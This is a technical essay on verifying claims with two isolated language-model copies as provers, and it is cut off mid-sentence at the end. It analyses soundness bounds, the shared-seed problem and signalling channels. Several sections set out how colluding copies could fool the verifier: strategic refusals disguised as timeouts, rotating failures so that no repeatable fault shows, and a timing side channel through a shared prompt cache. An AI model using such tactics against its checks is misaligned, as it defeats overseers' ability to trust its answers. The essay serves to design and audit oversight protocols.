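Copies of a model that share a seed use the same random noise when sampling, but their logits can still differ slightly, even for the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and on a shared server the order may depend on which other requests the machine is processing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats reproducibility as two problems, with seeding as the remedy for random sampling and special serving software for numerical differences.

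The numerical differences are tiny, but one changed token can change all the text after it. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced a case in which a logit at the 280th token came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625. This reversed the order of the two leading candidates, and the texts diverged from that token on. According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs. They always took the most probable token, so there was no random sampling for a shared seed to control.

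Karvonen and colleagues replayed a provider's output on a second machine with the same seed and found that over 98% of tokens matched. This is close enough to show whether the provider ran the model it advertised, but not to reproduce whole answers reliably. At a 98% match rate, if mismatches were independent, a 100-token answer would come out identical about 13% of the time.

Operators can now get exact repetition with some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the serving program SGLang that accepts a seed for each request and fixes the order of the additions. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt. The deterministic mode always produced one, but was about 34% slower on average. Qi and colleagues instead keep the shape of the computation constant. They tested,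 without random sampling, whether the output stayed the same when the other requests in the batch changed. It did in 52.59% of comparisons with ordinary serving and in all of them with their method. One version of the method took less than 1% longer than standard batching.

Rounding differences do not affect soundness as long as they are unrelated to the questions, because they can then count as part of $r$. If one copy's rounding varied with the other copy's question, it would be a signalling channel. Rounding differences can affect completeness a good deal. If two honest copies rely on a shared seed to choose the same colouring, a single rounding difference may lead them to choose different ones, and the verifier would then reject a true claim. Writing the colouring into both copies' instructions is a safer way to make them agree.

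### Keeping the questions independent of the seed

The second line of the proof fails if the seed carries information about the questions. The most that the copies can then achieve is

$$\sum_r \rho(r)\,\max_{a,b}\sum_{s,t}\pi(s,t\mid r)\,V\big(a(s),b(t)\mid s,t\big),$$

where the best strategy may differ for each seed because the question probabilities do. A seed that determines both questions allows a pass rate of 1.

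In the triangle game, labelled copies can pass every time if the seed reveals only whether the verifier will ask about the same corner or about neighbours, which is one bit. Both copies answer red in the first case, and one answers red and the other blue in the second. Unlabelled copies gain nothing from this bit because they still have to use a single colouring, so their limit remains 5/6.

An operator could leak such a bit by accident. Programmers often start every random number generator in a project from the same number, such as 42. If the verifier's program and the copies' sampling software do this with the same kind of generator, the draw that selects the question also appears in the noise that shapes the answers. It is uncertain whether a model would learn to exploit this, since the noise reaches it only through its effect on the tokens. But soundness has to hold against every strategy,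 so the verifier can't rely on the model failing to learn this one.

The risk is greater when another copy of the model writes the questions, which is tempting when the claim is about a long document or a large program and good questions are hard to generate mechanically. If that copy decodes deterministically from a prompt the provers know, each prover can use the shared weights to run the same computation and obtain both questions. Each prover can then usefully simulate the other, because it no longer lacks the other's question.

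Sampling the questions at a high temperature doesn't help if the question writer has the provers' seed. *Break Step* rebuilt the random draws from the seed and recovered 98% of the tokens that two models had written, including at least 97% of those that were not the model's first choice. With draws from another seed, it recovered only 4% of the tokens that were not the first choice. Using a different model to write the questions doesn't always help either, because a common seed also correlates the outputs of models that number their vocabulary in the same way.

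Even with a separate seed, a question writer may still pick some questions more often than intended. This is a milder problem, because the averaging argument still holds with the writer's actual question probabilities in place of the intended ones. In the triangle game, the provers can arrange to fail only on the rarest pair, so the value is 1 minus the probability of that pair. If the writer picks one of the six pairs only 1% of the time, a false claim passes 99% of the time. It is safer to have the model write a large pool of questions and an independent random source pick from it.

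Retries can also break the independence between the seed and the questions. Suppose the copies fail and the operator, taking this for a glitch, runs them again on the same questions with a new seed. If the seed picks evenly among six strategies that each fail on a different pair of questions, each attempt fails with probability 1/6, and the chance that three attempts all fail is 1 in 216. By rerunning the copies until they pass, the operator selects a seed that suits the questions. A repeat therefore needs fresh questions, and the failed run has to stay in the record.

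### Counting refusals as failures

Models sometimes decline to answer, run out of time or produce something that the verifier's program can't read. Discarding these rounds and calculating the pass rate from the rest makes the pass rate a ratio of two averages, and the averaging argument does not bound a ratio.

Two copies with a shared seed can exploit this by using the seed to select a guess, $t^*$, for the second copy's corner. The second copy answers red if its corner is $t^*$ and otherwise refuses. The first copy assumes that the guess is right and chooses the colour that would pass. The copies complete one third of the rounds and pass all of them. The trick works for any game in which the first prover can always find an answer that passes with the second's, and the completion rate is one divided by the number of questions the second prover might get.

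On the triangle, the copies can complete even more rounds. Suppose they use the strategy that fails only when the first copy gets corner 2 and the second gets corner 0. If the second copy refuses whenever it gets corner 0, the other four of the six pairs all pass, so the completion rate is 2/3.

This version works without a seed, but the verifier would then soon notice that it never gets an answer about corner 0. Using a shared seed to vary which corner the second copy avoids spreads the refusals evenly over the corners, so they look like ordinary time-outs.

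The bound weakens gradually as refusals become more common. A strategy that answers all six pairs fails at least one of them, and every corner at which a copy refuses removes at least one more pair from the count, two for the first such corner. The number of failures is therefore at least half of what remains after subtracting 4 from the number of completed pairs. Averaging over seeds and dividing by the completion rate $c$ gives, for $c$ of at least 2/3,

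$$\Pr[\text{pass} \mid \text{completed}] \;\le\; \frac12 + \frac{1}{3c}.$$

When 90% of rounds are completed, dishonest copies can pass up to 87% of the completed rounds, and when 80% are completed, up to about 92%. If the verifier counts every refusal as a failure, the limit returns to 5/6, because a refusal is then an answer that never passes. Honest copies then also fail a round whenever they time out, so the operator has to keep time-outs rare.

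Physicists have the same difficulty in Bell tests, which measure pairs of particles at two separate detectors to find out whether plans fixed in advance could explain the results. Cleve and colleagues note that the limit on such plans, called a Bell inequality, is analogous to the classical value of a game. Real detectors miss some particles. If experimenters discard those rounds, a plan could in principle exceed the limit by also determining when particles go undetected. Physicists close this *detection loophole* by using detectors efficient enough that they can keep those rounds in the count.

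### Average scores and worst cases

The bound of 5/6 applies to an average over the six question pairs. A verifier could instead score the copies on the pair where they do worst, and by that measure a shared seed helps them a great deal.

Every deterministic strategy fails at least one pair every time, so its worst-case pass rate is 0. But for each of the six pairs, some deterministic strategy fails only that pair. If the copies use the shared seed to pick one of these six strategies uniformly at random, they pass each pair with probability 5/6.

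| What the copies use | Best average over the six pairs | Best pass rate on the worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 5/6 | 0 |
| Separate seeds | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Shared seed, no labels | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Shared seed and labels | 5/6 | 5/6 |

With separate seeds, copies that toss a coin for every answer pass each pair with probability 1/2. To do better than 1/2 on all six pairs, each copy would have to give one colour more often than the other at every corner. Always answering with the more frequent colour would then pass every pair, which no strategy can do. Unlabelled copies with a shared seed use the same colouring, so they can only vary which of the three neighbour pairs they fail, and each of these passes at most 2/3 of the time.

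In *What Can Be Computed without Communications?*, Arfaoui and Fraigniaud analyse a game with the same feature. Each of two players learns whether they have been selected. Both must answer yes unless both have been selected, in which case at least one must answer no. Any fixed plan fails on some input. If the players use a shared random number to choose which of three inputs to fail on, they succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every input. A known protocol in which players toss only their own coins guarantees a success probability of about 0.62. Averaged over the four inputs, the shared-randomness protocol and a fixed plan that fails on only one input both succeed 3/4 of the time.

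The difference matters for tests that look for a repeatable fault. Suppose an engineer puts each of the six pairs to the copies 20 times, with new seeds, and flags any pair on which they fail more than half the time. If the copies are deterministic and defend the false claim, the engineer is certain to flag a pair. Copies that rotate their failures fail about three times in 20 on every pair, so the engineer will almost never flag one. In both cases, the copies fail about 20 of the 120 rounds.

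### What honest provers need shared randomness for

If shared randomness doesn't help dishonest provers, the verifier has no reason to forbid it. Honest provers need it in *zero-knowledge* proofs, from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. More precisely, a fast program called the simulator could have produced the whole conversation without access to the provers, either exactly (perfect zero-knowledge) or with a negligible difference (statistical zero-knowledge).

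Ben-Or and colleagues used the shared tape to let the provers *commit* to a bit $m$, which means fixing it now and revealing it later. The tape holds a random number $r$, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier picks a secret bit $c$ and sends it to the first prover, who replies with

$$E = \sigma_c(r) + m \pmod 3,$$

where $\sigma_0$ leaves $r$ as it is and $\sigma_1$ swaps 1 and 2. To reveal the bit, the second prover sends $r$, and the verifier solves for $m$. Until then $E$ tells the verifier nothing, because $r$ is equally likely to have each of its three values.

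The shared randomness hides the bit. The second prover can't change the bit reliably, because it is separated from the first prover and never learns $c$. Suppose $r$ and $m$ are both 1. To make the verifier read the bit as 0, the second prover would have to send 2 if $c=0$ and 0 if $c=1$, so it succeeds at most half the time. With $n$ repetitions its chance falls to $2^{-n}$.

Bellare, Feige and Kilian (1995), in *On the role of shared randomness in two prover proof systems*, proved that some shared randomness is unavoidable. Provers that share randomness can give statistical zero-knowledge proofs for everything in NEXP, the full range of multi-prover proofs. Without it, they can do so only for problems that a fast randomised program could solve given instant answers to NP questions. Dwork and colleagues found an even stricter limit for proofs with very short messages. Without a shared random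 string, their kind of zero-knowledge proof works only for problems that the verifier could solve alone. The provers' answers would then be independent, so the verifier could use the simulator to learn how each prover answers each question and work out the result without them.

For copies of a model, this gives the seed a second role with stricter requirements. Soundness holds even if everyone knows the seed, as long as the questions are independent of it, but zero-knowledge requires keeping the seed secret from the verifier, who could otherwise read the committed bits immediately. An operator who sets the seeds and also acts as the verifier therefore gets a sound proof but not a zero-knowledge one. Dwork and colleagues also have the provers share new random bits before each run. Reusing a seed would instead repeat the same $r$ and could expose the bits that $r$ was meant to hide.

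Bellare and colleagues also found that the power of two-prover proofs depends on correlation between the verifier's questions. With a single prover, the verifier can send its random bits as questions without losing power. The natural two-prover version of this result holds only if NEXP equals PSPACE, which complexity theorists do not expect.

If the verifier picked two corners of a 101-corner ring independently, they would be identical or neighbouring in only 3 of every 101 rounds, and the other rounds would test nothing. In proofs for NEXP, the number of possible questions is exponential, so independently chosen questions would almost never be related. The verifier must therefore choose questions that are correlated with each other but independent of the provers' shared seed.

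### Training two provers together

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) asked whether neural networks could learn to play the verifier and the provers instead of following a hand-written protocol. They treated the exchange as a game in which the verifier tries to reach the right verdict and the provers try to get the claim accepted. They proved that a verifier and a single prover form a valid proof system exactly when they are in an approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the verifier. There, the verifier commits to its strategy first, knowing that the prover will choose the best reply to it.

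Their Theorem 11 extends this to two provers with the same goal. The equilibrium must now be *correlated*, meaning that the provers may base their choices on a common random signal, as the 1988 rules allow. The theorem therefore requires the verifier to withstand shared seeds.

The theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't guarantee training will find it. In the triangle game, two copies that toss separate coins pass half the time, and neither can improve by changing only its own strategy. If training got stuck there, an experimenter would measure a pass rate of 1/2 for a false claim that could pass at a rate of up to 5/6. Estimates of soundness from trained provers may therefore be too optimistic.

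Hammond and Adam-Day tested the two-prover protocol on two tasks. In one, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each had the same structure. A verifier with one prover learned to do this almost perfectly, but the two-prover protocol brought no improvement. They attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple one-prover solution that is harder to learn with several provers.

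The other task was closer to scalable oversight. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and the stronger GPT-4o served as the provers. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug that the researchers had inserted with a language model. After eight rounds of training, the one-prover and two-prover protocols improved accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test item ten times, and the two-prover protocol had the fewest items that the verifier got wrong every time.

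That count estimates the worst case over programs, which is closer to what soundness requires than average accuracy is. But it covers only the provers that this training produced, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their trained systems lack the guarantees of the underlying theory. Their verifier also writes its own questions, so the averaging argument would apply to it only if those questions were independent of the provers' seeds.

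## Where copies stand among local, quantum and no-signalling correlations

The bound of 5/6 on the triangle holds for provers who share a plan and random bits. Provers who share certain other resources can exceed it, even if neither hears the other's question. Physicists sort the possible correlations into sets, each larger than the last. The set that copies of a model belong to determines which soundness bound applies to them and what it means if they exceed it.

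### Five sets of joint answers

Suppose the verifier plays many rounds and records how often each pair of answers follows each pair of questions. These frequencies estimate $p(a,b\mid s,t)$, the probability that the provers answer $a$ and $b$ when asked $s$ and $t$. What the provers share determines which of these distributions they can produce:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{independent:}\quad & p(a,b\mid s,t)=p_1(a\mid s)\,p_2(b\mid t)\\
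\text{local:}\quad & p(a,b\mid s,t)=\sum_r \rho(r)\,p_1(a\mid s,r)\,p_2(b\mid t,r)\\
\text{quantum:}\quad & p(a,b\mid s,t)=\langle\psi|\,X_s^a\otimes Y_t^b\,|\psi\rangle\\
\text{no-signalling:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_b p(a,b\mid s,t)\ \text{is the same for all } t,\quad \sum_a p(a,b\mid s,t)\ \text{is the same for all } s\\
\text{unrestricted:}\quad & p(a,b\mid s,t)\ge 0,\quad \textstyle\sum_{a,b}p(a,b\mid s,t)=1
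\end{aligned}
$$

Independent provers may each toss coins, but nothing links their tosses. Local provers also share a random value $r$, which has probability $\rho(r)$ whatever the questions are. Physicists call $r$ a hidden variable, but *Bell nonlocality* (2013) points out that it can equally be thought of as shared random bits. Quantum provers share a pair of entangled particles with joint state $\psi$. Each prover measures its own particle, and the matrices $X_s^a$ and $Y_t^b$ describe the measurements for each question and result. The no-signalling condition requires only that neither prover's answers, taken alone, reveal anything about the other's question. In the unrestricted set, each answer may depend on both questions.

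Each set contains the ones before it. The second is larger than the first because its provers share randomness, and only provers that do can switch between joint plans together, as copies with a shared seed do.

A pass rate cannot show whether provers share randomness, because it is a single linear score. In *Playing Nonlocal Games with Little to No Shared Randomness*, Xu and Chitambar (2026) note that provers without shared randomness can reach the maximum of any such score. Xu and Chitambar detect shared randomness by looking at several scores at once.

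### The best pass rate in each set

Independent and local provers can pass the triangle game with probability at most 5/6. Entangled provers can pass with probability $\cos^2(\pi/12)$, or about 0.933, using a strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe and prove optimal. Each prover measures its particle at an angle that depends on its corner, then turns the result into a colour. If the two angles differ by $\theta$, the colours match with probability $\cos^2\theta$.

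For corners 0, 1 and 2, the first prover can use the angles −15°, 45° and 105°, and the second 0°, 60° and 120°. When both get the same corner, their angles differ by 15°, so the colours match with probability $\cos^2 15^\circ \approx 0.933$. When they get neighbouring corners, the angles differ by 75° or 105°, and the colours differ with the same probability. The provers therefore fail on each of the six question pairs about 6.7% of the time. Neither prover learns anything about the other's corner, because each colour comes up half the time whatever the other prover does.

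A no-signalling distribution can pass every time:

$$
p(a,b\mid s,t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{if } V(a,b\mid s,t)=1,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The first answer is a random colour. The second is the same colour if the provers are asked about the same corner, and the other colour if they are asked about neighbouring corners. Each prover gives each colour half the time, so its answers carry no information about the other's question. But separated provers cannot produce this distribution, even with entangled particles, because choosing the answers requires knowing both questions. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) makes the general point that some no-signalling strategies require communication, although the provers could not use them to send a message.

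A verifier can accidentally help the provers produce such a correlation if its messages to one prover depend on what the other has said, as Crépeau and Yang (2018) explain in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs*. Choosing all the questions in advance avoids this.

Provers in the unrestricted set have a simpler way to pass every time. The first always answers red, and the second reads the first's question to know whether to answer red or blue.

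| Set-up | Smallest set that covers it | Best pass rate on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic copies | Independent | 5/6 |
| Copies with independent seeds | Independent | 5/6 |
| Copies with a shared seed | Local | 5/6 |
| Copies with a shared prompt that does not depend on the questions | Independent if the prompt is fixed, local if it is drawn at random | 5/6 |
| Provers with entangled particles | Quantum | about 0.933 |
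| Provers helped by a device that uses both questions but reveals neither | No-signalling | 1 |
| Copies in one shared context | Unrestricted | 1 |

The first four rows assume that the copies have no other link.

### Why isolated copies stay local

Let $r$ now stand for everything other than the questions that could affect the answers, including the weights, the seeds and random hardware faults. If the copies are isolated and $r$ is independent of the questions, averaging over $r$ as before gives exactly the formula for a local distribution. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so under the same conditions, copies of a more capable model also produce only local correlations.

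The argument could fail only if the machines shared something that a classical variable $r$ cannot describe. Transistors rely on quantum physics, but a processor passes on ordinary bits, which anyone can copy. *General properties of Nonsignaling Theories* states that parties who share only classical information produce local correlations. A random number generator that measures a quantum process does not change this unless its particles are entangled with particles at the other machine.

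An experiment on the odd cycle game gives an idea of the equipment that separated provers would need to exceed the local bound. In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (2024), Drmota, Main and colleagues trapped two strontium ions about two metres apart and entangled them before every round, which took about 30 milliseconds on average. Each player then measured its ion with laser pulses that depended on the corner it had been given. On the triangle, the players passed at a rate about 26 standard errors above the local bound of 5/6. The researchers counted every round, so missing results could not have inflated the score.

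Copies of a model in a data centre share no entangled particles. An operator could in principle give them access to some through a tool, and would then need a proof that is sound against quantum provers. Otherwise, soundness against classical provers is the right standard.

### What changes for quantum and no-signalling provers

A test that is sound against classical provers can fail against entangled ones. In the magic square game, two provers claim that they can fill a 3×3 grid with zeros and ones so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd one. This is impossible, because the rows would make the grid's total even and the columns would make it odd. The verifier asks the first prover for a whole row or column and the second for one cell of it. Classical provers pass at most 17/18 of the time, but Cleve and colleagues give a quantum strategy that always passes. The verifier's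 consistency check relies on each cell having a fixed value, and *Quantum Proofs* (Vidick and Watrous, 2016) describes how entanglement undermines this intuition.

Other protocols do withstand entangled provers, and they let a verifier check more than NEXP. *MIP*=RE* (2020) proves that two entangled provers and one round are enough for every problem in RE, the class of problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that the verifier can set harder tasks because honest provers may use entanglement too. No-signalling provers have the opposite effect. According to *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (2019), two of them let the verifier check exactly PSPACE, the same class as a single ordinary prover. If the number of provers may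 grow as a power of the input's length, the class is EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. These results assume a reasonable gap between the completeness and soundness thresholds.

Requiring soundness against every no-signalling strategy would therefore give up much of the benefit of a second prover just to guard against correlations that isolated copies can't produce.

### Using the bound to detect leaks

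If copies pass more often than the local bound allows, and luck is not a plausible explanation, either the copies are not isolated or the test is faulty. The test might be faulty because its questions are predictable, the seed carries information about them, or the operator discards refusals.

An operator can use this to check the whole set-up, but only with a claim known to be false. If the claim might be true, a high pass rate may simply mean that it is. The triangle game is a good control because its claim is false and the bound is exact.

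Local copies pass 50 fresh rounds in a row with probability at most

$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^{50}\approx 0.00011,$$

or about one in 9,100, even if they remember earlier rounds. Provers with entangled particles could pass 50 rounds in a row about 3% of the time, so a run of this length is much stronger evidence against local copies than against quantum ones.

A leak need not be reliable enough to produce an unbroken run. Drmota and colleagues use an inequality that turns a pass rate into an estimate of how much of the behaviour a local strategy could explain. Suppose a share $q$ of rounds follows a local strategy and the rest always pass. The overall pass rate $\omega$ is then at most $\tfrac56 q+(1-q)$, which gives

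$$q\le 6(1-\omega).$$

If copies pass 90% of the time in the long run, a local strategy accounts for at most 60% of the rounds, and the rest must involve a leak. Local copies would pass at least 90% of 1,000 rounds with probability below one in 70 million.

Occasional leaks take longer to find. If the second copy sees the first copy's question in one round out of ten, the pass rate rises from 5/6 to at most 0.85. The operator then needs about 4,500 rounds for the expected excess to reach three standard deviations.

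A pass rate below the bound doesn't prove that the copies are isolated. Two copies may share a context and still answer from a fixed colouring, which passes 5/6 of the time. They may also be too weak to exploit the shared context, or may fail on purpose. Telling the copies to pass by any means makes the test more informative, but they may still use a channel in a later proof that they didn't use in the triangle game.

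The operator can also test for signalling directly by checking whether one copy's answers vary with the other's question. Suppose the first copy always answers red and the second can see the first's corner. When the second copy gets corner 1, it answers red if the first also got corner 1 and blue if the first got corner 0, so the operator can detect the leak by counting its answers in each case. If the first copy instead picks its colour at random and the second can see that colour too, both colours come up equally often in every case. The count then misses the leak, but the pass rate of 1 still reveals it. Copies that use a channel badly may have a low pass rate but be detectable by the count, so it is worth running both checks.

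### Claims that language models violate Bell inequalities

Since 2025, several papers have reported that language models exceed a local bound. If isolated copies had done this, the argument for classical soundness would be in doubt.

The papers use the *CHSH inequality*, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Each of two parties gets one of two questions, $A$ or $A'$ for the first and $B$ or $B'$ for the second, and answers +1 or −1. Let $E$ be the average product of the two answers for a given pair of questions. Then local parties satisfy

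$$\big|E(A',B')+E(A',B)+E(A,B')-E(A,B)\big|\le 2.$$

Entangled parties can reach $2\sqrt2\approx 2.83$, and no-signalling ones can reach 4. In the corresponding game, the highest pass rates are 3/4 for local parties, about 0.85 for entangled ones and 1 for no-signalling ones.

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose good examples of the phrase "The Animal Acts". Question $A$ offers a horse or a bear, and $A'$ a tiger or a cat. Question $B$ offers growling or whinnying, and $B'$ snorting or meowing. In a guided conversation, both models reached the maximum CHSH value of 4. Over 81 repetitions, a prompt that encouraged imagination gave 2.25 for ChatGPT and 2.12 for Gemini, while a neutral prompt gave 3.09 for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini.

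For each pair of questions, the model saw all four combinations of answers, such as "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Whinnies", and picked one. It therefore saw both questions and gave both answers in the same context, which puts it in the unrestricted set. A single prompt also usually asked for ten repetitions of all four tests. Under these conditions, a score of 4 requires only ordinary knowledge of animals: the horse whinnies or snorts, the tiger growls and the cat meows.

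ChatGPT's choice of animal depended on the pair of sounds. With the neutral prompt, it picked the tiger over the cat 78% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 4% of the time when they were snorting and meowing. If separate provers had given these answers, the one choosing the animal would have had to know the other's question.

Sienicki (2026) objected that calculating a CHSH score from prompts is not a Bell test, which would need isolated instances, randomly chosen questions and repeated trials under controlled sampling. Sienicki also pointed out that a score of 4 exceeds the quantum limit, so it can't be evidence of especially strong quantum entanglement. In a reply, Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), two of the original researchers, agreed that future experiments should use independent sessions and called their study exploratory. They defended using "entanglement"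 more broadly, for a connection of meaning between concepts, which does not require the no-signalling condition to hold. That broader usage does not change what isolated copies can do.

Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues did use separate instances in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025). They had language models with different personas interpret sentences containing two ambiguous words, and the personas served as the questions. Eight runs gave scores from 1.2 to 2.8. All the scores above 2 came from runs of 50 trials or fewer, and the largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83.

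The follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026), covered 32 models. Each trial used four instances with no shared state, one for each persona. Ten trials were planned for each of 1,621 combinations of model, words and sampling settings, and 577 of these combinations scored above 2.

These scores can't be evidence of a link between the instances, because all four answer in every trial. For one ambiguous word, let $A$, $A'$, $B$ and $B'$ now stand for their answers, each +1 or −1. With the signs that Agostino and colleagues use, the score for that trial is

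$$AB-AB'+A'B+A'B' = A(B-B')+A'(B+B')=\pm2,$$

since one bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. An average of such numbers can't exceed 2, even if the instances had discussed their answers with each other. Higher scores must come from the way the data were processed. A likely cause is that the researchers rescale each trial's products to a vector of length one before combining them, which can inflate the total.

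The same formula offers a simple explanation for their finding that every model's scores cluster around 2. If all four instances choose the most common meaning of a word, every product is 1 and the score is exactly 2.

A proper Bell test would use separate trials for each pair of questions, and it would need many more than ten per pair. Suppose three of the four answers are always +1 and the fourth, $B'$, is a coin toss. The true score is exactly 2, which local copies can achieve. With ten separate trials for each pair, the measured score would exceed 2 about 41% of the time by chance.

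## Shared context, memory and environment as signalling channels

When copies beat the local bound on the triangle game, information may be leaking between them, but the result doesn't show where. To find the leak, the operator has to check everything the copies share for ways that one copy's question could reach the other. Weights, seeds and opening instructions are safe if the operator fixes them before the verifier draws its questions and independently of that draw. Files, caches and the verifier's own follow-up questions are less safe because they can change during questioning.

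### A test for signalling channels

Something that two copies share is a *signalling channel* if changing the first copy's question can change the distribution of the second copy's answers, or the other way round. In symbols, a channel from the first copy to the second exists if, for some strategy and some questions $s$, $s'$ and $t$,

$$\Pr[b \mid s, t] \neq \Pr[b \mid s', t].$$

The definition covers every strategy the copies could follow, including ones they have never tried. A shared folder is therefore a signalling channel even if neither copy has opened it.

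A shared system prompt and today's date both pass the test, because neither depends on which corners the verifier asks about. A running clock may fail it unless the verifier asks its questions at fixed times, because the first copy could answer slowly for certain corners and so delay the second copy's question.

A device that uses both questions but reveals neither passes this test, although it lets the copies win every round. The operator can detect such a device by holding all random bits fixed, including the device's own, and changing only the first copy's question. The second copy's answer must then stay the same. Copies that meet this stricter condition in both directions produce only local correlations.

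With deterministic serving, the operator can test this by comparing the second copy's output token by token before and after the change. Even one changed token shows that a channel exists. Identical outputs are weaker evidence that there is no channel, since the copies may not have used one that was available.

### Common channels

| What the copies share | Can one copy's question reach the other? | How to prevent it |
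|---|---|---|
| A system prompt or date fixed beforehand | No | Not needed |
| One context window | Yes, in full | Give each copy its own context |
| Memory that persists across conversations | Yes, if a copy can read it before the round ends | Freeze it during the round |
| A scratch store | Yes | Give each copy a private store |
| A package cache | Yes, if requests leave visible traces | Use separate, read-only snapshots |
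| A prompt cache | Yes, if a copy can time requests | Give each copy its own cache |
| A batch on one server | Yes, through rounding | Use separate machines or fix the order of the additions |
| A verifier that asks follow-up questions | Yes, if they depend on the other copy's answers | Choose all questions in advance |
| Weights that change between questions | Yes | Freeze the weights |

The last row is an exception to the rule that shared weights are harmless. Suppose an operator keeps training the model on its recent conversations and updates the weights after the first copy answers but before the second does. The second copy's weights then depend on the first copy's question.

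The prompt cache is a less obvious channel, because it doesn't put one copy's text into the other's context. A language model turns each token of its context into lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. The same opening text always gives the same keys and values, so servers store and reuse them. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a shared cache looks up entries by their text, regardless of who sent it. Reuse makes responses faster, so the response time shows whether someone has recently sent the same opening.

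*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 language model providers for prompt caching by measuring response times. It detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default and each use renews it, which is easily long enough to span a round of questioning.

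A copy that only reads and writes text cannot measure response times. A copy with tools to send and time requests to the server they share could find out whether the other copy recently received a particular question. On the triangle, one such yes-or-no result is enough to win every time. If the copies colour corners 0, 1 and 2 red, blue and red, they fail only when the first gets corner 2 and the second gets corner 0. So when the second copy gets corner 0, it only has to find out whether the first got corner 2.

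Providers can close the channel between customers by giving each one a separate cache, although *Mirage* (2026) notes that this loses the savings from prompt openings that several customers share. Separate customer caches don't help an operator who runs two copies under the same account, because the provider treats both as one customer. The operator needs a separate cache for each copy, or can cache only the common instructions and leave the questions out. Anthropic's system allows the second option because the customer can mark where the cached part ends.

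Batching is a weaker channel. The other requests in a batch can change a model's output through rounding, as Qi and colleagues measured, so a long question to one copy could change a token in the other copy's answer. The copies would have trouble using this channel because rounding changes a token only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but a soundness proof can't rely on that difficulty.

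### Follow-up questions that repeat an answer

The verifier itself can also carry information between the copies. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2018) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd protocol. The verifier sends a random string to the first prover, passes the first prover's reply to the second, and accepts if the second returns the original string. The provers can always pass without communicating directly, because the first can reply with the string itself, which the verifier then delivers to the second.

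Such a verifier could easily arise when a model or a person improvises the questions. It might ask the second copy, "The other copy says that corner 2 is red. Do you agree?" From this question, the second copy learns both what the first copy was asked and what it answered.

Passing on only the first copy's answer can still be risky, depending on how much of it the verifier repeats. If the verifier in the triangle game tells the second copy only the colour the first copy gave, the best pass rate doesn't rise. Any two-colouring gives two neighbouring corners the same colour, so the second copy can't tell from the colour which of them the first copy was asked about, and the copies still fail at least one of the six question pairs. If the verifier forwards the first copy's whole sentence, the first copy can word its answer differently for corner 2, and the copies then pass every time.

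Crépeau and Yang criticize the soundness proofs for overlooking information that the verifier itself might carry between the provers. They do not claim that any published protocol is unsound.

They describe a rule that prevents this. What the verifier sends to a prover may depend only on what that prover has sent it and on random choices the verifier made beforehand. In their own model, each prover has a separate verifier. The verifiers agree on the questions before questioning starts, have no contact during it, and give their records to a judge at the end. Babai and colleagues' two-prover test fits this model because its verifier can choose all the first prover's questions, and the one it will repeat to the second, in advance.

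### What a leak does to the guarantee

Copies that share one context window are equivalent to a single prover, since one prover could give both sets of answers. The class of problems the verifier can check therefore shrinks from NEXP to PSPACE. Crépeau and Yang likewise state that soundness is impossible for any problem outside PSPACE if the provers may have a signalling resource.

When each prover answers just one question, a leak in one direction is enough for this. If the second copy sees the first copy's question, the pair can do whatever a lone prover could do if it had to answer $s$ before hearing $t$, which is how the lone prover won the triangle game.

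Smaller leaks do limited damage. Suppose the copies exchange at most $c$ bits during the questioning and pass with probability $p$. Now remove the channel and let them use shared randomness to guess all $c$ bits in advance, with each copy acting as if it had received the guessed bits. The guess is right with probability $2^{-c}$, and when it is right they answer exactly as they would have with the channel. As Suruga (2026), in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*, explains, the result is a strategy without communication that passes with probability at least $2^{-c}p$. This can't exceed the value $\omega$ of the game, so

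$$p \le 2^{c}\,\omega.$$

For example, copies that cannot communicate pass 50 consecutive rounds of the triangle game with probability at most about 0.011%. If they can exchange ten bits in total during those rounds, the limit rises by a factor of 1,024, to about 11%.

For one round of the triangle game, the bound is useless even at one bit, since twice 5/6 is more than 1. No argument could give a useful bound here, because one bit is enough to win. The first copy only has to signal whether its corner is 2. A test can tolerate a small leak only if the gap between honest and dishonest provers is large.

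### Memory of earlier rounds

A copy that remembers earlier rounds may seem to have a similar advantage, because it has seen dozens of questions and knows which answers passed. Physicists have examined the same worry about Bell tests: one pair of particles might leave a record in the equipment that affects measurements on later pairs. *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole* (Barrett, Collins and colleagues, 2002) analyses the worst case, where each side has access to all earlier questions and results from both sides.

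They found that such a memory can't raise the chance of passing a fresh round. Whatever happened earlier, the two sides enter the new round with some plan that they fixed before its questions existed, and the local bound applies to every such plan. For the triangle game, this gives

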